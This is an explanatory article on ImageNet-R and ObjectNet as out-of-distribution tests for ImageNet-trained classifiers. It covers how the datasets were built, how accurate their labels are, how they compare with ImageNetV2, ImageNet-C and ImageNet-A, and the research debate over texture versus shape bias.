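# ImageNet-R and ObjectNet as out-of-distribution tests of ImageNet-trained vision models

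## What an out-of-distribution test asks of an ImageNet classifier

ImageNet-R and ObjectNet are sets of test images that researchers use to measure how well a program that learned to name objects from ordinary photographs can still name them when they look different. ImageNet-R contains renditions of objects, such as drawings, toys, sculptures and tattoos, instead of ordinary photographs of the real things. ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects in unusual poses and unexpected rooms, taken from unusual angles. Both sets share object classes with ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train most image classifiers of the 2010s.

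The loss of accuracy can be very large. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, the paper that introduced ImageNet-R, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) tested ResNet-50, a 50-layer neural network used as a standard baseline. It misclassified 7.9% of ImageNet photographs covering 200 kinds of object, and 63.9% of renditions of the same 200 kinds. The interpretation of such a result depends on how the two sets of images differ and on the images used to train the network.

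### ImageNet-1K and its scores

ImageNet holds about 14 million photographs, filed under the nouns of WordNet, a lexical database of English. Most classifiers train on ImageNet-1K, a subset made for an annual recognition contest, whose organisers settled its classes in 2012. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers built it. They chose 1,000 classes, none of which contains another, and favoured fine distinctions, including 120 breeds of dog. They gathered candidate photographs by entering each class's names, in several languages, into image search engines. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then voted on whether each picture showed the class. ImageNet-1K has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (fifty per class) and 100,000 test images. The organisers withheld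 the test labels, so researchers usually report accuracy on the validation set. When the organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels.

An ImageNet classifier takes in the pixels of an image and puts out 1,000 scores, one per class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. A standard classifier has no score for "none of these", so it names one of the 1,000 classes whatever the picture shows. For $N$ test images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and with $T_k(x_i)$ standing for the $k$ highest-scoring classes,

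$$\text{top-}k\text{ accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[y_i \in T_k(x_i)\right].$$

Top-1 accuracy counts only the model's best guess, while top-5 accuracy gives credit if the label is among its five best. The contest organisers adopted top-5 because each photograph has one label even when it shows several things. A picture of a strawberry beside an apple may be labelled "strawberry", although "apple" is also a correct answer. Papers on distribution shift mostly report top-1. On that measure, AlexNet, which won the 2012 contest, gets about 56% of the validation images right, and ResNet-50 gets about 76%.

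### When the images change and the labels do not

The validation images were held out from training but collected through the same search-and-vote procedure as the training images, so accuracy on them is called *in-distribution accuracy*. It supports inferences only about average performance on future images from the same source. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained fifty ResNet-50s with identical procedures, varying only the random seed. All fifty scored close to 75.9% on the validation set, but that score left substantial uncertainty about how each would perform on images of another kind.

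To make "another kind" precise, treat each labelled image as a draw $(x, y)$ from a probability distribution $P(X, Y)$ over images and labels. In the definitions of *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, test data are *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when the training and test distributions differ. The joint distribution factors into $P(X)$, which describes which images turn up and how often, and $P(Y \mid X)$, which describes the correct label for a given image. A *distribution shift*, in the sense that matters for ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, changes only the images:

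$$P_{\text{train}}(X) \neq P_{\text{test}}(X), \qquad P_{\text{train}}(Y \mid X) = P_{\text{test}}(Y \mid X).$$

Statisticians call this covariate shift. The equality on the right needs justification, because ImageNet's annotators were told to accept only photographs and to reject paintings and drawings. The training distribution therefore gives almost no weight to a line drawing of a lighthouse and, strictly, does not determine its label. The equality holds because people call the drawing a lighthouse, so human agreement helps make such a test well defined and also serves as a check on its quality.

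"Out-of-distribution" also refers to a different problem, detecting that an image belongs to no known class. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two problems as separate axes. For example, a driving system that was never trained on bicycles faces a semantic shift when it encounters one, and should flag it as unknown. At night, the same system should still recognize the categories it knows, despite the unfamiliar light.

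*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test set for each problem. ImageNet-O contains pictures of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, such as a Tyrannosaurus, which resembles ImageNet's triceratops. Any label a classifier gives these images is wrong, so the score depends on whether its confidence is lower than on ordinary images. ImageNet-A contains only ImageNet classes and is scored by plain accuracy. ImageNet-R and ObjectNet are tests of the same kind as ImageNet-A, because the correct answer is among the classes the model was trained on.

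Whether an image is out-of-distribution also depends on the training set. Blurred photographs are out-of-distribution for a model trained only on ImageNet, whose pictures are mostly clean. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a collection of some 400 million images scraped from the web, and easily found the same kinds of blur, noise and compression damage that a standard robustness test applies. That test is therefore no longer out-of-distribution for a model trained on LAION-400M.

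In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) distinguish a *natural shift*, where the test images are unmodified, from a *synthetic shift*, where someone has edited existing images to test robustness. A lighthouse photograph that software has altered to look like an oil painting is a synthetic shift, while an actual painting of a lighthouse is a natural one.

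### What makes a shifted test informative

D'Amour and colleagues use the term *stress test* for an evaluation that probes a model with specifically designed inputs, and they give ObjectNet as an example. A model can score poorly on such a test for many reasons, most of them uninteresting. Five conditions, scattered across the literature, help rule out the uninteresting ones.

The test must use classes the model was trained on, and its score must be compared with an ImageNet score on the same classes. ResNet-50's error on the ImageNet validation set is about 24% over all 1,000 classes but only 7.9% over the 200 classes of ImageNet-R, which leave out many near-identical pairs. Its error on renditions is 63.9%, an increase of 56 percentage points on matched classes. Comparing that error with the 1,000-class figure would understate the increase as 40 points.

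People must also still be able to label the images. If a picture is too dark or too strange for a person to name, a model's failure on it is weak evidence about the model. Taori and colleagues restricted their natural shifts to test sets whose labels humans had thoroughly reviewed, reasoning that an ideal classifier would then lose little or no accuracy.

It also helps if the kind of change has a name. A researcher who sees accuracy drop from 76% to 64% on "different photographs" doesn't know what to fix, but a drop on rotated objects would make that clearer. The test set's makers should not choose images because one particular model failed on them, since the score would then partly measure resemblance to that model. Finally, the training data should not contain images of the kind under test. This last condition depends on whoever trains the model, while the test set's makers can arrange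 the other four themselves.

### Three other test sets for ImageNet classifiers

| Test set | Classes shared with ImageNet-1K | Source of the images | Intended difference from the validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1,000 | New photographs from Flickr | None |
| ImageNet-C | 1,000 | The validation images, altered by algorithm | 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths |
| ImageNet-A | 200 | Web photographs that two ResNet-50s got wrong | Difficulty for ResNet-50 |
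| ImageNet-R | 200 | Art, toys and other renditions, mostly from Flickr | The medium of depiction |
| ObjectNet | 113 | New photographs by crowd workers | Pose, viewpoint and background |

**ImageNetV2** is a replication. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, went back to Flickr, took pictures uploaded in a similar period to the originals, gave Mechanical Turk workers nearly the same task, and drew 10,000 new images, ten per class. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points across a wide range of models, and the best one went from 83% to 72%. To find out why, the group split the difference between the old error rate $L_S$ and the new one $L_{S'}$ into three parts, where $\mathcal{D}$ and $\mathcal{D}'$ are the distributions behind the old and new test sets:

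$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_{\mathcal{D}}) + (L_{\mathcal{D}} - L_{\mathcal{D}'}) + (L_{\mathcal{D}'} - L_{S'}).$$

The leading explanation for the drop in accuracy on the new test set is a difference between the two image distributions. With 10,000 images, sampling error is only about one percentage point either way. If a decade of tuning on the old validation set had caused much of the drop, newer models, which had more tuning behind them, should have lost their advantage on the new images. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the old set went with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of models hardly changed.

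Recht and colleagues could produce such a difference by changing how they selected images. For each image they knew the share of workers who had accepted it as an example of its class. Average accuracy was 2.1 points above the original level when they chose only the most widely accepted images, and 11.8 points below it when they matched the acceptance rates of the original validation set. All the images were correctly labelled Flickr photographs. The researchers could not explain why the less widely accepted ones were harder, but guessed that object size, photographic filters and unusual poses might be responsible.

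Part of the drop on ImageNetV2 came from a statistical bias in the replication procedure. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) measured the acceptance rates again, corrected for this bias, and estimated that only about 3.6 of the original 11.7 points remained unexplained. ImageNetV2 is good evidence that progress on ImageNet was real and carried over to new photographs. It is of little use for testing a particular weakness, because it was designed to match the original test set and the remaining differences have not been identified.

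**ImageNet-C** offers the opposite bargain. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took the validation images and ran them through 15 algorithms that imitate noise, blur, bad weather and digital damage such as heavy compression, each at five strengths. Since some corruptions are harder than others, they divide a model's errors by AlexNet's. For model $f$ and corruption $c$, with $E_{s,c}$ the top-1 error at strength $s$,

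$$\text{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}},$$

and the average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error. AlexNet scores 100 by construction and ResNet-50 scores 76.7. Much of that improvement is just higher accuracy on clean images. When Hendrycks and Dietterich measured how far each model's error rose above its own clean error, the gain from AlexNet to ResNet all but vanished.

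ImageNet-C specifies its changes more exactly than any other test set. A researcher can see that a model fails on fog at strength four but handles changes in brightness, and the labels carry over from the original photographs. It is less clear whether these results predict behaviour on unedited photographs. Taori and colleagues compared 204 models and asked whether those that did unusually well on corruptions for their ImageNet accuracy also did unusually well on ImageNetV2. The correlation was weak ($r = 0.24$), though this is a demanding test because ImageNetV2 contains no particular corruption for a robust model to resist. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues instead compared a synthetic corruption with its real counterpart. They collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs and found that results on artificial blur did track results on real blur. Together, these findings suggest that results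 on synthetic corruptions predict results on their real counterparts but on little else. None of the 15 corruptions corresponds to a change in an object's pose or in the medium that depicts it.

ImageNet-A consists of unedited photographs chosen to be hard for classifiers. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues downloaded pictures from Flickr, iNaturalist and DuckDuckGo and showed each to two ResNet-50s in ten different crops. They threw out any picture that either network got right in any crop, or for which either gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then capped how many pictures of one class could share the same wrong prediction, and picked clear images by hand. For the dragonfly class, 81,413 downloads shrank to 8,925 after the ResNet filter, 1,452 after the cap, and 80 after the hand selection. The full set has 7,500 images. The graduate students who built the set label roughly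 90% of the images correctly, while a newly trained ResNet-50 gets 2.17% right.

ImageNet-A's images are hard for other networks too. DenseNet-121, which played no part in the filtering, scores around 2%, and DeiT-small, a vision transformer with a quite different design, scores 19%. The dataset therefore exposes weaknesses that many models share, but its scores don't rise evenly with ImageNet accuracy. Taori and colleagues plotted one against the other and found that the slope changes sharply at ResNet-50. Weaker models score near the 0.5% expected from random guessing among 200 classes, while above ResNet-50 each extra point on ImageNet brings at least eight on ImageNet-A. A model in that range can improve quickly by making different mistakes from ResNet-50. The total score also doesn't separate different causes of failure. Looking through candidate images, the dataset's creators saw some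 networks label a picture as a hummingbird because it showed a hummingbird feeder, others misled by colour and texture, and others that mistook tricycles for bicycles.

### What renditions and controlled photographs add

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues said they built new test sets because existing ones varied several factors at once "in unspecified ways", so nobody could settle why a method helped or failed. ImageNet-R changes the medium in which an object appears. An embroidered or sculpted strawberry keeps much of a strawberry's shape but loses its natural texture, so the score helps show whether a network depends on that texture. People chose the images by search term and by eye, without using a network to filter them. ImageNet's rule against paintings and drawings keeps most renditions out of the training set, though a few classes, such as "triceratops", already contain many.

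*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes ObjectNet as photographs that crowd workers took under controls for background, rotation and viewpoint. Objects in web photographs often appear in typical settings, so a network can learn to predict "cow" from green pasture. That shortcut stops helping when the collectors assign settings at random. ObjectNet scores therefore help show how much a model relies on typical backgrounds and poses, which ImageNet-C cannot test because its corrupted images keep their original background and pose.

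Neither ImageNet-R nor ObjectNet isolates a single cause of error. ImageNet-R pools tattoos with plush toys and video-game graphics, and ObjectNet varies background, rotation and viewpoint together. Both target a more specific kind of shift than ImageNetV2 or ImageNet-A, but a less specific one than ImageNet-C. They also test different abilities, so a model that improves on one may not improve on the other. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues tested methods on shifts in renditions, blur, geography and camera operation, and found none that helped consistently across all of them.

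The makers of a test cannot control what data a model was trained on. The same group also tested a network first trained on about a billion Instagram pictures, and it did better on ImageNet-R. They did not conclude that the extra data improved generalisation, because Instagram, unlike ImageNet, has many renditions.

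## How ImageNet-R was collected

ImageNet contains few renditions because its makers told annotators to accept "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues collected the kinds of pictures that this instruction had excluded. They had good reason to think that people could still name the objects. They cite a 1988 study in which Irving Biederman and Ginny Ju found that people recognise scenes in line drawings as quickly and accurately as in photographs, and experiments in which chimpanzees recognised shapes in drawings.

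The photos-only rule worked well, though not perfectly. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, trained a classifier to separate ordinary photographs from stylised pictures. It marked about 1.2% of ImageNet's training images as stylised, some 15,000 pictures. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, used trained annotators to relabel all 50,000 validation images and flag every object that appears as a toy, drawing or other likeness, such as a woollen cucumber. Of the 31,448 images that show a single ImageNet class, at least 410 (1.3%) carry the flag. ImageNet's training set therefore includes some renditions, about one in every eighty images, whereas ImageNet-R consists almost entirely of them.

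### The choice of 200 classes

ImageNet-R covers 200 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1K. The most practical reason is that renditions of some classes are harder to find. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues found it easier to collect renditions of strawberries than of radiators, and a class with only a few pictures would give a very noisy score.

Reliable labels also required a smaller list of classes. The Norwich terrier and the Norfolk terrier are separate ImageNet classes that are hard to tell apart in photographs and harder still in a cartoon or an embroidery. With both breeds in the test, annotators would have made many mistakes, and some correct predictions would have counted as errors.

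The researchers also wanted each error to be egregious, an aim they took from the earlier ImageNet-A. In the ImageNet-A paper, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues argue that mistaking a Persian cat for a candle exposes a classifier's faults more than confusing two terrier breeds. The two test sets' lists of 200 classes differ, though. For example, ImageNet-A leaves out "snow leopard" as too rare, but ImageNet-R includes it.

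A few classes were a poor fit for ImageNet-R because ImageNet already contained many renditions of them. The clearest case is "triceratops", which ImageNet-R leaves out. Nobody can photograph a living triceratops, so Volkov and colleagues class every triceratops image in the validation set as a rendition. A network trained on ImageNet learns the class from physical models and drawings, so more of them would hardly be out-of-distribution.

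The resulting list leans heavily towards things that people like to draw, sew and sculpt. Animals account for 112 of the 200 classes, and the rest include musical instruments, vehicles, weapons and food. A high score is evidence that a model can recognise renditions of popular subjects, but it is unclear how well it would recognise renditions of less popular ones, such as radiators.

The list also does not fully meet the aim of making errors egregious. It keeps 31 dog breeds, which make up 15.5% of the classes, compared with 12% in ImageNet-1K. It drops the Norwich and Norfolk terriers but keeps both the toy and standard poodles, as well as the whippet and the Italian greyhound. Poodle varieties differ mainly in size, which a drawing often doesn't show, so some errors on ImageNet-R are understandable. Most pairs of classes are much less alike, and labelling a painted lemon as a lighthouse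 is a clear failure. A network trained on all 1,000 classes can also predict one of the 800 that are not in ImageNet-R, unless the researcher restricts its outputs when scoring.

### From search query to test image

After choosing the classes, the team searched for images, mainly on Flickr, by combining each class name with a word for a style, such as "lighthouse cartoon." Many of the results didn't match the search terms, so Mechanical Turk workers selected those that did, using a modified version of the ImageNetV2 interface. Graduate students then checked the label of each selected image by hand and removed images that showed more than one class.

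The final set has 30,000 images, an average of 150 per class, against 50 per class in the ImageNet validation set.

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues do not report what share of workers had to accept a picture. On ImageNetV2, the choice of acceptance rate moved average accuracy by about 14 points, and it might well have shifted ImageNet-R scores too. Comparisons between models on the same 30,000 images do not depend on the threshold, but the size of the drop from ImageNet probably does.

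People selected the ImageNet-R images without using a neural network. The dataset catalogue of the machine-learning library TensorFlow wrongly describes ImageNet-R as containing only images that ResNet-50 models misclassify, a description that fits ImageNet-A. ResNet-50 classifies 36.1% of ImageNet-R correctly, so the collectors cannot have removed every image it could classify.

Filtering by a network would also have risked gathering wrong labels, because a classifier that correctly recognises a mislabelled picture is marked wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this on ImageNet's validation images with 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet labels. Of the images that all 66 got wrong, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. Careful selection by people can largely offset the effect. Guo estimates that 10% of the labels are wrong in ImageNet-A, whose makers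 chose the final images by hand, which is about the same share as in ImageNet.

### How good the labels are

Volkov and colleagues estimated label errors in ImageNet-R indirectly, using two models that tend to make different mistakes: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, a Google model that matches images with text. When two such models agree on an answer and the label differs, the label is a suspect. The models also agree on wrong answers now and then, so the researchers needed a baseline. On ImageNet validation images from the same 200 classes, scored against their corrected labels, the models' shared answer was wrong 2.97% of the time. On ImageNet-R the two models agreed on 22,622 images, and their shared answer differed from the label in 4.99% of them. The researchers attributed the excess of about two percentage points to wrong labels, which gives 456 images. They did the same for other test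 sets:

| Test set | Images | Estimated wrong labels | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 456 | 1.5% |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 436 | 2.3% |
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 436 | 4.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 2,861 | 5.6% |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 433 | 5.8% |

ImageNet-R has the lowest share, as one would hope after two rounds of human checking and a class list chosen to reduce label noise.

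The ImageNet-R figure is not a strict lower bound, although Volkov and colleagues call it one. The calculation assumes that the two models make shared mistakes as often on the new images as on ImageNet's, which the paper's own results give reason to doubt. On the 410 flagged validation images, GPT-5.4 scored 2.3 points lower than on single-class images in general, and SigLIP2-g 3.8 points lower. Some of the excess disagreement with the labels on ImageNet-R may therefore come from models misreading renditions whose labels are correct. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out the 7,378 images on which the two models disagreed, some of which surely have wrong labels. A label error rate of a few per cent could not explain why ResNet-50 misclassifies 63.9% of the set, but it would matter more for comparing models that score above 90%.

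### Sixteen styles

The repository that distributes the images, Hendrycks (2020), *ImageNet-R(endition) and DeepAugment*, lists sixteen sources of renditions. Ten are mostly flat pictures: paintings, sketches, cartoons, graphics, patterns, graffiti, tattoos, video-game images, and images found under "art" or "deviantart". The other six are made objects: toys, sculptures, origami, embroidery, and things of plastic or plush. The styles are not classes for the network to predict, so the correct answer for an origami crab is just the kind of crab.

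The repository's list is also an untidy classification of visual styles. DeviantArt is a website where artists post their work, so that label indicates where a picture probably came from but little about how it looks. A plush panda could count as a plush object or a toy. *Vision-Flan* (2024), a collection of training tasks for models that take both images and text, includes a task of naming the style of an ImageNet-R image. The task's fifteen possible answers overlap only partly with the repository's list. They include "sticker" and "misc" but have no entry for patterns, plastic objects or plush objects. Such labels still let researchers break a score down roughly by style.

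Such a breakdown is useful because the overall score depends on the mix. If $n_s$ of the $N$ images have style $s$, and a model gets a share $a_s$ of them right, then

$$\text{accuracy on ImageNet-R} = \sum_s \frac{n_s}{N}\, a_s .$$

The collectors set no quota for any style, so each style's weight in the overall accuracy, $n_s/N$, depends on which images people had uploaded to Flickr and which passed the two rounds of checking. Improving on a common style therefore raises a model's score more than improving equally on a rare one, although the collectors did not choose the weights to reflect importance.

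The mix of styles also varies between classes, since some subjects appear mostly as toys and others mostly as paintings or tattoos. If a model does well on pandas and badly on cannons, it may recognise pandas better, or the panda images may be in easier styles. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need the same styles in the same proportions for every class.

### Several changes at once

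A change of style alters several visual features at once. A line drawing removes colour and surface texture and usually the background. A plush lion differs from a real one in texture and proportions, but it is still a solid object, photographed with shadows and a room behind it. Embroidery adds a texture of its own, and a cartoon may exaggerate the shape. When accuracy falls on ImageNet-R, the score alone does not show which of these changes caused the drop.

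Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues used a more controlled design for another dataset in the same paper, StreetView StoreFronts. It contains Google street-level photographs of shop fronts and records when, where and with which camera each was taken. The training images were taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019 with one camera system. Each shifted test set changes the country, the year or the camera and keeps the other two fixed. Error roughly doubled for France and barely changed for an older camera or an earlier year, so the researchers could attribute the loss to the change of country. ImageNet-R doesn't allow this kind of inference because it has no matched pairs, such as a photograph and a painting of the same lighthouse in the same position. Someone would have had to make the paintings for such pairs. The researchers instead collected 30,000 existing pictures that people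 had made for their own purposes, which meant giving up this control.

What counts as a rendition is also uncertain. Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled 1,000 ImageNet-R images by hand, mainly by texture. They counted images with fine surface detail as natural and those with flat or simplified texture as renditions. They found 859 renditions, 119 ambiguous images and 22 that looked like natural photographs. The ambiguous images included tattoos with much of the hand or back in view, and sculptures with real objects around them. Both would fit ImageNet-R's definition of a rendition, which depends on what the object is rather than how its surface looks, so a tattoo of a tiger qualifies however much skin surrounds it. A finely carved wooden duck and a two-line sketch of a duck may be very different problems for a network that depends on texture, but ImageNet-R counts them equally.

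### Line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch

Some of the images in ImageNet-R are line drawings from an earlier test set, ImageNet-Sketch, which Wang, Ge and colleagues introduced in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019). They had developed a training method that discourages a network from relying on small local patches, and they wanted a test on which colour and texture would be of little help. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name, cleaned the results by hand, and aimed for 50 drawings in each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. When a class had too few, they added flipped and rotated copies.

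Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues removed mirrored duplicates and completely black images before adding the drawings to ImageNet-R. They also dropped every drawing of the "pirate ship" class, which they say Wang and colleagues had collected incorrectly. ImageNet-R still has pirate ships in other styles, as one of its 200 classes. At about 50 per class, the borrowed drawings make up at most about 10,000 images, or a third of ImageNet-R.

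Researchers often report scores on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch side by side, but the two sets share some images, so gains on one partly carry over to the other. ImageNet-Sketch covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes, including the near-identical terriers, and contains only sketches. Researchers who want independent evidence can drop the sketches from ImageNet-R before scoring it, which leaves the paintings, toys, sculptures and other renditions that ImageNet-Sketch lacks.

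## Why drawings, toys and sculptures are hard for ImageNet models

ResNet-50 misclassifies almost two thirds of ImageNet-R, although human annotators could name the objects. The best-known explanation is *texture bias*, a tendency to classify objects by surface pattern, whereas people rely on shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout, such as a patch of fur, and shape as all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside its outline. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues had this explanation in mind when they built ImageNet-R.

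The texture explanation consists of three claims: that ImageNet networks use texture, that this causes their errors on ImageNet-R, and that training them to prefer shape would fix those errors. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the evidence is much stronger for the first than for the other two.

### From texture to errors on renditions

A network can classify most ImageNet photographs from small details alone. Geirhos and colleagues report results for BagNets, variants of ResNet-50 that process an image in small patches and cannot use the spatial relations between distant parts. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, in images 224 pixels wide, a BagNet reaches 86.4% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, against 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show the outline of most objects, it still reaches 70.0%. Such patches also contain colour and fragments of edges,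 so the result shows that local information is often sufficient, a slightly weaker claim than that texture is.

Training gives a network little reason to learn more than it needs. Standard training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $p(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class of training image $x_i$. Nothing in the formula depends on how the network arrived at that probability. If fur alone lets it give "tabby cat" a probability of 0.99, the image adds only about 0.01 to the sum, and learning the shape of a cat's ears could save no more than that. Geirhos and colleagues put the point as a question: "If textures are sufficient, why should a CNN learn much else?" A CNN is a convolutional neural network, the family to which ResNet-50 belongs.

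Renditions can replace or remove the texture that was sufficient to identify an object in a photograph. In a photograph of a koala, a network can answer correctly using either the grey fur or the outline, with its round ears and broad nose. In a knitted koala, rows of woollen stitches replace the fur, and ImageNet's photographs show that pattern on cardigans and socks. A network that relies on shape should still recognise the koala, while one that relies on texture may choose an item of clothing. An origami koala has the texture of plain folded paper, which doesn't suggest any particular class.

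### How well people recognise drawings

The argument assumes that people can recognise objects by shape alone. Biederman and Ju support this with their finding that people recognise line drawings as well as photographs, though later experiments suggest that whether people do equally well on both depends on the conditions. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2016) showed people line drawings and colour photographs of natural scenes, and covered each image with a mask after a varying delay. People classified the drawings more accurately than the photographs when the delay was 13 milliseconds, but less accurately when it was longer.

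*Effect of surface characteristics and style of production on naming and verification* found that line width, exposure and contrast changed how long people took to name line drawings of common objects. So people can recognise objects without texture, but they use colour and surface detail when they have time to take them in.

### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos and colleagues first tested networks on silhouettes and on drawings made of edges, and the networks did much worse than people. They found this result hard to interpret, because the networks had never seen such images and might have failed for that reason alone. So they wanted images that looked more like photographs but combined the shape of one class with the texture of another.

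The test images were made from 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, spread over 16 broad categories such as cat, car and bottle. The texture for an animal was usually a patch of skin or fur, and the texture for a manufactured object was a crowd of copies, such as many bottles side by side. Only pictures that all four test networks classified correctly were kept. A style-transfer algorithm, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, combined them into 1,280 images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The analysis excluded 80 of these because their shape and texture came from the same category.

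Participants saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 category icons. For the networks, the researchers mapped the 1,000 ImageNet classes onto the same 16 categories. They then calculated

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}},$$

where $n_{\text{shape}}$ counts the answers that matched the shape and $n_{\text{texture}}$ those that matched the texture. Answers that matched neither drop out of the formula.

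People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Another group of people, who were told to ignore shape and name the texture, still often chose the shape.

The texture bias of ordinary networks comes largely from the photographs they train on rather than from their design. Geirhos and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which style transfer had repainted every photograph to look like a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer predicted the class, and the network's shape bias rose to 81%.

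### Does the experiment measure what networks use?

Several later studies question the experiment, including its images. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to identify either the shape or the texture in samples of the images. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was fairly good for shapes, at 0.73, but only 0.29 for textures. ImageNet networks that could answer with any of their classes named the shape correctly 4% of the time and the texture 21% of the time, on average. Limiting the possible answers to the benchmark's own categories raised these figures to 20% and 30%, partly by turning wrong predictions into right ones.

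Shape bias depends only on the ratio of shapes to textures a network identifies, so a network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score, 80%, as one that identifies 80% and 20%. The score can therefore rise because a network has become worse at texture, without becoming better at shape. Kim and colleagues found a case of this kind when they stored ResNet weights at lower and lower numerical precision, which reduced accuracy but raised the cue-conflict shape bias.

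One benchmark uses separate images for pure shape and pure texture. On it, a basic ResNet-50 had almost no preference, with a texture score of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. However, the benchmark uses ten categories with distinctive shapes and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberry and brain coral. The result shows that ResNet-50 can use both cues when each is clear, but not which it relies on more when they conflict.

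Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, objected that style transfer copies more than texture. A texture made from chairs includes pieces of chair and their colours, and it covers the background as well as the object. The icons that participants clicked on were also outlines, which may have pushed unsure people towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time from ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 50 photographs for each of 16 categories and tested twenty people alongside the networks. To suppress texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces and keeps edges. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a coarse grid to disrupt the overall outline and a finer one to disrupt the shape of parts.

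| Share of original accuracy kept | Texture smoothed | Shuffled in a 3×3 grid | Shuffled in a 6×6 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |

On this evidence, ResNet-50 depends mainly on *local shape*, the form of parts such as a paw or a handle, and loses only a fifth of its accuracy without fine texture. But the researchers chose photographs that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, so the figures may not hold for harder ones. Shuffling also creates sharp borders between the pieces, which may cause errors in addition to those caused by the missing shape.

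The comparison has a deeper difficulty, too. Shuffling might do more damage to an image than smoothing does, whatever the network relies on. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put both kinds of damage on one scale. They described every image by a fixed set of hand-designed features and measured how well those features separate the categories, as the ratio $J$ of the scatter between categories to the scatter within them. The damage done by an alteration is then

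$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}},$$

which is 0 if the categories remain as easy to tell apart as before. They blurred images to suppress texture and warped them on a grid to disrupt shape. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks they tested, including ResNet-50, lost more accuracy to blur than to warping, which reverses the conclusion of Burgert and colleagues.

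Blur is an imprecise way to remove texture, though. At a typical setting in the same study, it cut a measure of edge preservation to 57% of its original value, so some of the lost accuracy probably comes from lost shape. The edge-preserving smoothing used by Burgert and colleagues reduced accuracy less. The ranking of shape and texture therefore depends on how researchers remove each one, and neither study settles it.

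These papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because they measure different things. Cue-conflict tests measure *preference*, meaning which cue a model follows when shape and texture disagree, while suppression tests measure *reliance*, meaning how much accuracy on ordinary photographs depends on a cue. Researchers have begun to distinguish the two. *The Shape of Events* (2026), for example, presents a training method that raises cue-conflict scores and describes the gain as a shift in preference rather than a reduction in reliance on texture.

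Both measures are relevant to ImageNet-R. A knitted koala resembles a cue-conflict image because its woolen texture is associated with other classes, while a pencil sketch resembles an image with its texture suppressed. ImageNet networks use texture and tend to follow it when it conflicts with shape. The evidence does not show that they ignore shape or that texture is their most important cue.

### Does reliance on texture cause the errors on ImageNet-R?

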